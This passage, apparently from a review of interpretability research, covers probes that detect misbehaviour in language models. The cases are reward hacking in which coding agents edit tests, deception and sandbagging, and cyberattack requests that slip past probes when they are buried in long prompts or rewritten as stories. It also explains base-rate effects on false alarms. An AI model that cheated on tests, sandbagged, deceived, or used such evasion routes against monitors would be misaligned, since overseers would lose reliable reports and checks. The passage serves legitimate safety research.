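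The training and test sets contain different programming problems, and the main AUROC compares honest and dishonest attempts at the same problem, so recognising which problems invite cheating does not improve a detector's score. The best detector reached 0.997, but it combines probes with 22 surface features of the finished code and tests. On test-set problems where the agent could edit the tests, 98.2% of the attempts with shortcuts had changed them, so checking for edited tests would catch nearly all of these. The blog post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports a similar result with a small model and an arithmetic task, where the probes were nearly perfect but so were simple checks of the output.

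Probes have a clearer advantage when a shortcut leaves no obvious trace in the output or when someone wants to stop it while it is happening. Jiang and colleagues' detector can run on activations alone, before the agent has finished writing.

Deception detectors have transferred less well. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with scenarios in which the model plays a character who may lie. The probe had an AUROC of 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

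The activations contained the information the probe needed. Yoo and Skapars reduced them to the 100 directions in which the training data varied most. Probes trained on the new datasets within this smaller space scored between 0.87 and 0.95. Yoo and Skapars then trained a probe on the original data using only a few of the 100 directions, chosen for their success on the new data. With about 14 directions, the AUROC on sandbagging rose from 0.606 to 0.832. This procedure needs labelled examples from the new data, so it shows what is possible but is not a fair test of transfer.

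As an alternative, a language model read examples for each direction and rated how general the contrast seemed. A probe using the 19 highest-rated directions raised the harder insider-trading result from 0.706 to 0.881, but it raised the sandbagging result only to 0.662. The original probe had apparently relied on features specific to role-play, even though more general ones were available.

A probe can also fail simply because the input is long. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for requests to help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks, but 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts full of ordinary code. In the long prompts, a few suspicious tokens hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands.

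Taking the highest score instead solves this problem but gives the probe many more chances to raise a false alarm. One such probe missed 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages scores over short windows of tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. It still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

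### How often an alarm is right

When a behaviour is rare, most of a good detector's alarms can be false. Suppose a probe catches 95% of real cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others, and that one case in 1,000 is real. Among 100,000 cases, 100 are real. The probe flags 95 of these and 999 of the others, so about 91% of its alarms are false.

| | Real cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
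| Total | 100 | 99,900 |
| Alarms | 95 | 999 |

The probe raises 1,094 alarms, of which 95 are right, or about 9%. In general, if p is the share of real cases, s the share of them that the probe catches and f the false alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The share of the same probe's alarms that are correct varies widely with the base rate. When the prompt did not encourage shortcuts, Jiang and colleagues found them in 0.9% of attempts. At that rate, 46% of the alarms would be correct, compared with 99% at a rate of 50%, the lowest in Goodfire's study. A detector's results on a balanced test set are therefore a poor guide to how useful its alarms will be in practice.

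A detector can have a high AUROC and still produce mostly false alarms when real cases are rare. If the scores of real cases and other cases follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 that catches 95% of real cases also flags 5% of the others. With one real case in 1,000, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. Papers about detectors should therefore report the share of real cases they catch at a stated, low false alarm rate.

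Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many harmless examples. If a probe raises no false alarms on 3,000 of them, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%. The examples must also resemble real use, since a probe that rarely flags ordinary chat may flag every question about killing a Python process.

Kramár and colleagues chose their probes' thresholds by giving false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare. They gave false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity a much lower weight.

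In the same study, a language model decided the cases the probe was uncertain about. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide. In the example with 1,094 alarms, suppose a second check confirms 90% of the real cases among them and only 2% of the false alarms. That leaves about 86 real cases and 20 false alarms, so 81% of the remaining alarms are correct. The second check reads only about 1% of all cases. The gain will be smaller if both detectors tend to make the same mistakes.

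### What a detector adds to an explanation

Successful transfer makes some explanations of a probe's accuracy less likely. A probe that works in five languages probably does not depend on English words, and one that works on unfamiliar tasks probably does not depend on the topics of its training data. A probe can also point researchers to cases and tokens they should examine more closely, but its accuracy does not show how the behaviour it detects comes about.

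Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested the same directions as detectors and as steering vectors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each training pair for deception, the model's answer was the same unfinished true statement, and only an earlier instruction to be honest or deceptive differed. A probe could learn to detect traces of that instruction instead of deception, and testing it on held-out pairs would not reveal the problem. Bajwa and Poesio therefore based their conclusions on other datasets.

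Logistic regression gave the better detectors for deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, while the difference between averages gave the better steering vectors. For sycophancy, the reverse was true. Choosing the most accurate detector can therefore mean choosing a direction with less influence on the model's behaviour.

Jiang and colleagues used their detector to penalise shortcuts while they trained Qwen3-8B further. With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the model still produced honest, correct solutions. The detector also remained accurate as the model changed, even though training against a detector can teach a model to evade it. Its score tracked cheating closely enough to be useful in training, but the experiment did not show what inside the model had led it to cheat.
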